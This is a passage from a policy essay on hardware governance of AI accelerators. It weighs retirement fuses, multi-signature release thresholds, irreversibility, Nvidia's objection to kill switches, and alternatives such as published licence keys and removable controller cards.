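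| Signatures needed (k) | Chance of a wrongful burn | Chance of a blocked burn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three signatures seems reasonable here. Requiring four would make sense only if a wrongful burn were more than about 65 times as bad as a blocked one, and requiring two only if a blocked burn were at least 2.6 times as bad as a wrongful one.

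The owner should not be one of the five keyholders. An owner who wants to cheat will always sign, and so would need only two of the other four keys under a three-signature rule. The chance of a wrongful burn would rise from 0.12 to 1.4 per cent. Requiring the owner's consent in addition to three outside signatures would be safer, and would also prevent outsiders from ending services that the owner still wanted, such as the encryption of model weights.

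Real failures would not be independent. If all five parties kept their keys in the same type of device, and thieves had a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw in it, the chance of a wrongful burn would be at least 1 per cent whatever the value of k. Parties may also refuse strategically. When all five have to sign, each knows that the others can't proceed without it and may demand more in return for signing. Aarne and Petrie nevertheless expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules, because other states might otherwise combine against them. That argument is weaker for retirement, which removes restrictions, although a state might still want a veto over lifting them from a rival's chips.

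### Should the burn be irreversible?

If the next government can cancel a release, the chips' owner has to rely on that government's goodwill. An owner who expects the cap to return can't safely plan large training runs or promise computing power to customers for years ahead. A burnt fuse removes this uncertainty because no election or change of policy can bring the controller back. The promise to burn the fuse might matter even more before the agreement starts, because a state that would reject permanent outside control might accept a controller if it knew that the control would end.

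A controller left in place could also be abused. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation could be abused in many ways. For example, a coalition with enough votes could write a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one state. This remains possible with an inactive controller, even if its current rules allow everything. Someone also has to guard the controller's keys and patch its firmware long after the agreement that funded this work has ended.

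However, researchers might discover a serious danger from AI the year after the burn. Aarne and Petrie think flexHEG may be most valuable for its ability to adapt to risks that are hard to predict. They find a ratchet that only allows rules to become more permissive unsuitable in many cases, because new evidence may justify new restrictions. Petrie and colleagues similarly warn against irrevocably approving an AI model, since its full danger may become clear only long after its release. Burning a retirement fuse would, in effect, give that approval to every model the accelerator could ever run.

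The parties would also give up an option that may cost little to keep. If they leave the fuse intact this year, they can still burn it next year, but they can't reverse a burn. Waiting another year is worthwhile if

q × L > C

where q is the chance that they will need the controls during that year, L is the harm they would suffer without them, and C is the cost of keeping the controller for the year. With q at 2 per cent, waiting makes sense if the harm would be more than 50 times the yearly cost. If the controller's rules are permissive, the cost might be low. An owner would object that the same calculation could justify waiting every year, so that the promised release never came.

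The age of the chips affects this choice. Regaining control after a release would require manufacturers to produce new chips with controllers, which would then take about three to four years to displace the released ones. Releasing brand-new accelerators would therefore give up years of control over frontier training. Four-year-old accelerators are probably no longer much use for such training, so the parties would lose less by releasing them, though the owner would also gain less.

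Rival states could limit the risk further by retiring their chips in rounds. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar approach for binding commitments, in which each side commits some of its devices each round. If each state burned the fuses in 500 accelerators and inspected the other's chips before continuing, a mistake or betrayal would affect one batch instead of the whole stock.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

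Chip makers might refuse to build a controller that needs retiring. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., publicly rejected hardware kill switches in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that his statement appeared in English and Chinese after Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia executives over possible tracking features in its H20 chips. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

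In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that a built-in control would help hackers, because anyone who gained access to it could disable hospital scanners, traffic systems and other equipment that depends on GPUs. He says good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can shut a system down, and a kill switch deliberately creates such a weakness. He calls it "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government was to have access to the keys, but researchers found fundamental flaws in the system. Reber prefers optional software that customers control.

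In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill of that name, replies that the bill wouldn't require a kill switch. A chip's location can be estimated from the travel time of a signal, using software that the owner controls and that can't stop the chip. Unlike the Clipper Chip, this would need no new hardware and would give nobody access to the customer's data. The Action Fund also claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes is not a ban.

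This reply applies to location checks but not to a governance enclosure, which needs new hardware, has a guarantee processor that can read the data passing through it, and has a licence gate that can stop the chip. FlexHEG's supporters need other answers to Nvidia. Their design is open to inspection, so it is not a secret backdoor. It requires several signatures, so one stolen key is not enough to misuse it, and Petrie's scattered gates avoid a single point of failure within the chip. None of these measures gives control back to the user, and that loss of control remains the strongest part of Nvidia's objection.

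A retirement fuse would end the owner's dependence on the authority, which Nvidia fears, only once it was burnt, and blocking the burn could prolong that dependence indefinitely. If the fuse worked as intended, it would not be a second kill switch, because someone who stole the retirement keys could release chips but not disable them.

Nvidia has since changed its position on tracking. In December 2025, it presented Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips (Infobae). On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). This requirement doesn't contradict Nvidia's rejection of kill switches.

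### Four alternatives to a fuse

The simplest alternative is signed firmware that removes the rules. The whole enclosure keeps running, and the signers can still patch it or bring the rules back. As Aarne and Petrie point out, making updates voluntary creates a ratchet in practice, since users will install only the updates that benefit them. But nobody can then make users install a security patch either.

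Publishing the private key that signs licences would let owners issue their own. With Petrie's gates, a small program could sign a licence for each gate whenever the chip restarted. This could not be undone, because a published key can't be made secret again and Petrie's public keys are part of the circuit, so no update could replace them. In a flexHEG device, by contrast, the update signers might be able to install a new key.

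Publishing the key would release every chip that uses it, including stolen chips and those still under another agreement, unless each batch had its own key. The authority would also have to publish the secrets that it shares with some of Petrie's gates. If several parties hold separate keys, each one that publishes its key reduces the number of signatures that a cheat still needs. An intruder could even use a published key against an owner by signing a flexHEG licence that demands a nonexistent firmware version, which might block the accelerator until the owner supplied a valid licence.

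If the controller were on a removable card, such as a network card or a server's management module, the owner could retire it by swapping the card. Nobody could reverse the swap remotely, but anyone with physical access to the server could put the old card back. The accelerator and the new card would keep running, and their makers could still patch them. The owner could also swap the card while the agreement was in force, so this option is better suited to agreements that rely on inspections, where inspectors could notice a missing card, than to agreements that have to physically prevent cheating.

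An irrevocable baseline ruleset limits the authority's power without ending it. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because it would always allow sufficiently small computations. If the baseline allowed any work in isolated clusters of up to 100 accelerators, the data centre could split its 10,000 accelerators into 100 such clusters and train many small models, but it couldn't combine them for one large training run. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous baseline leaves little room for governance, while a very restrictive one is almost the same as having no baseline. Major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. The baseline would also be technically difficult to build into early devices.

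| Method | Who could reverse it | What keeps running | What nobody can patch afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement fuse | Nobody by the same route | The accelerator and its other firmware | The retirement circuit |
| Firmware without rules | The update signers, if they can get new firmware onto the chip | The whole enclosure | Nothing, as long as the signers issue updates and the owner installs them |
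| Published licence key | Nobody if the key is part of the circuit, otherwise the update signers | The licence checks and tamper sensors | Any gates and keys built into the circuit |
| Removable card | Anyone with physical access | The accelerator and the replacement card | Nothing, as long as their makers issue patches |
| Irrevocable baseline | Nobody, if it is in read-only memory | The guarantee processor, the sensors and the basic limits | The baseline rules |

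The data centre could combine the first two methods by installing firmware without rules and burning the fuses a year later. If the release proved to be a mistake, the parties could restore the cap during that year. The owner might doubt that the fuses would ever be burnt, so the parties could sign the retirement orders at the start, dated a year ahead. They could still restore the cap until the orders became valid, at which point the owner could burn the fuses.
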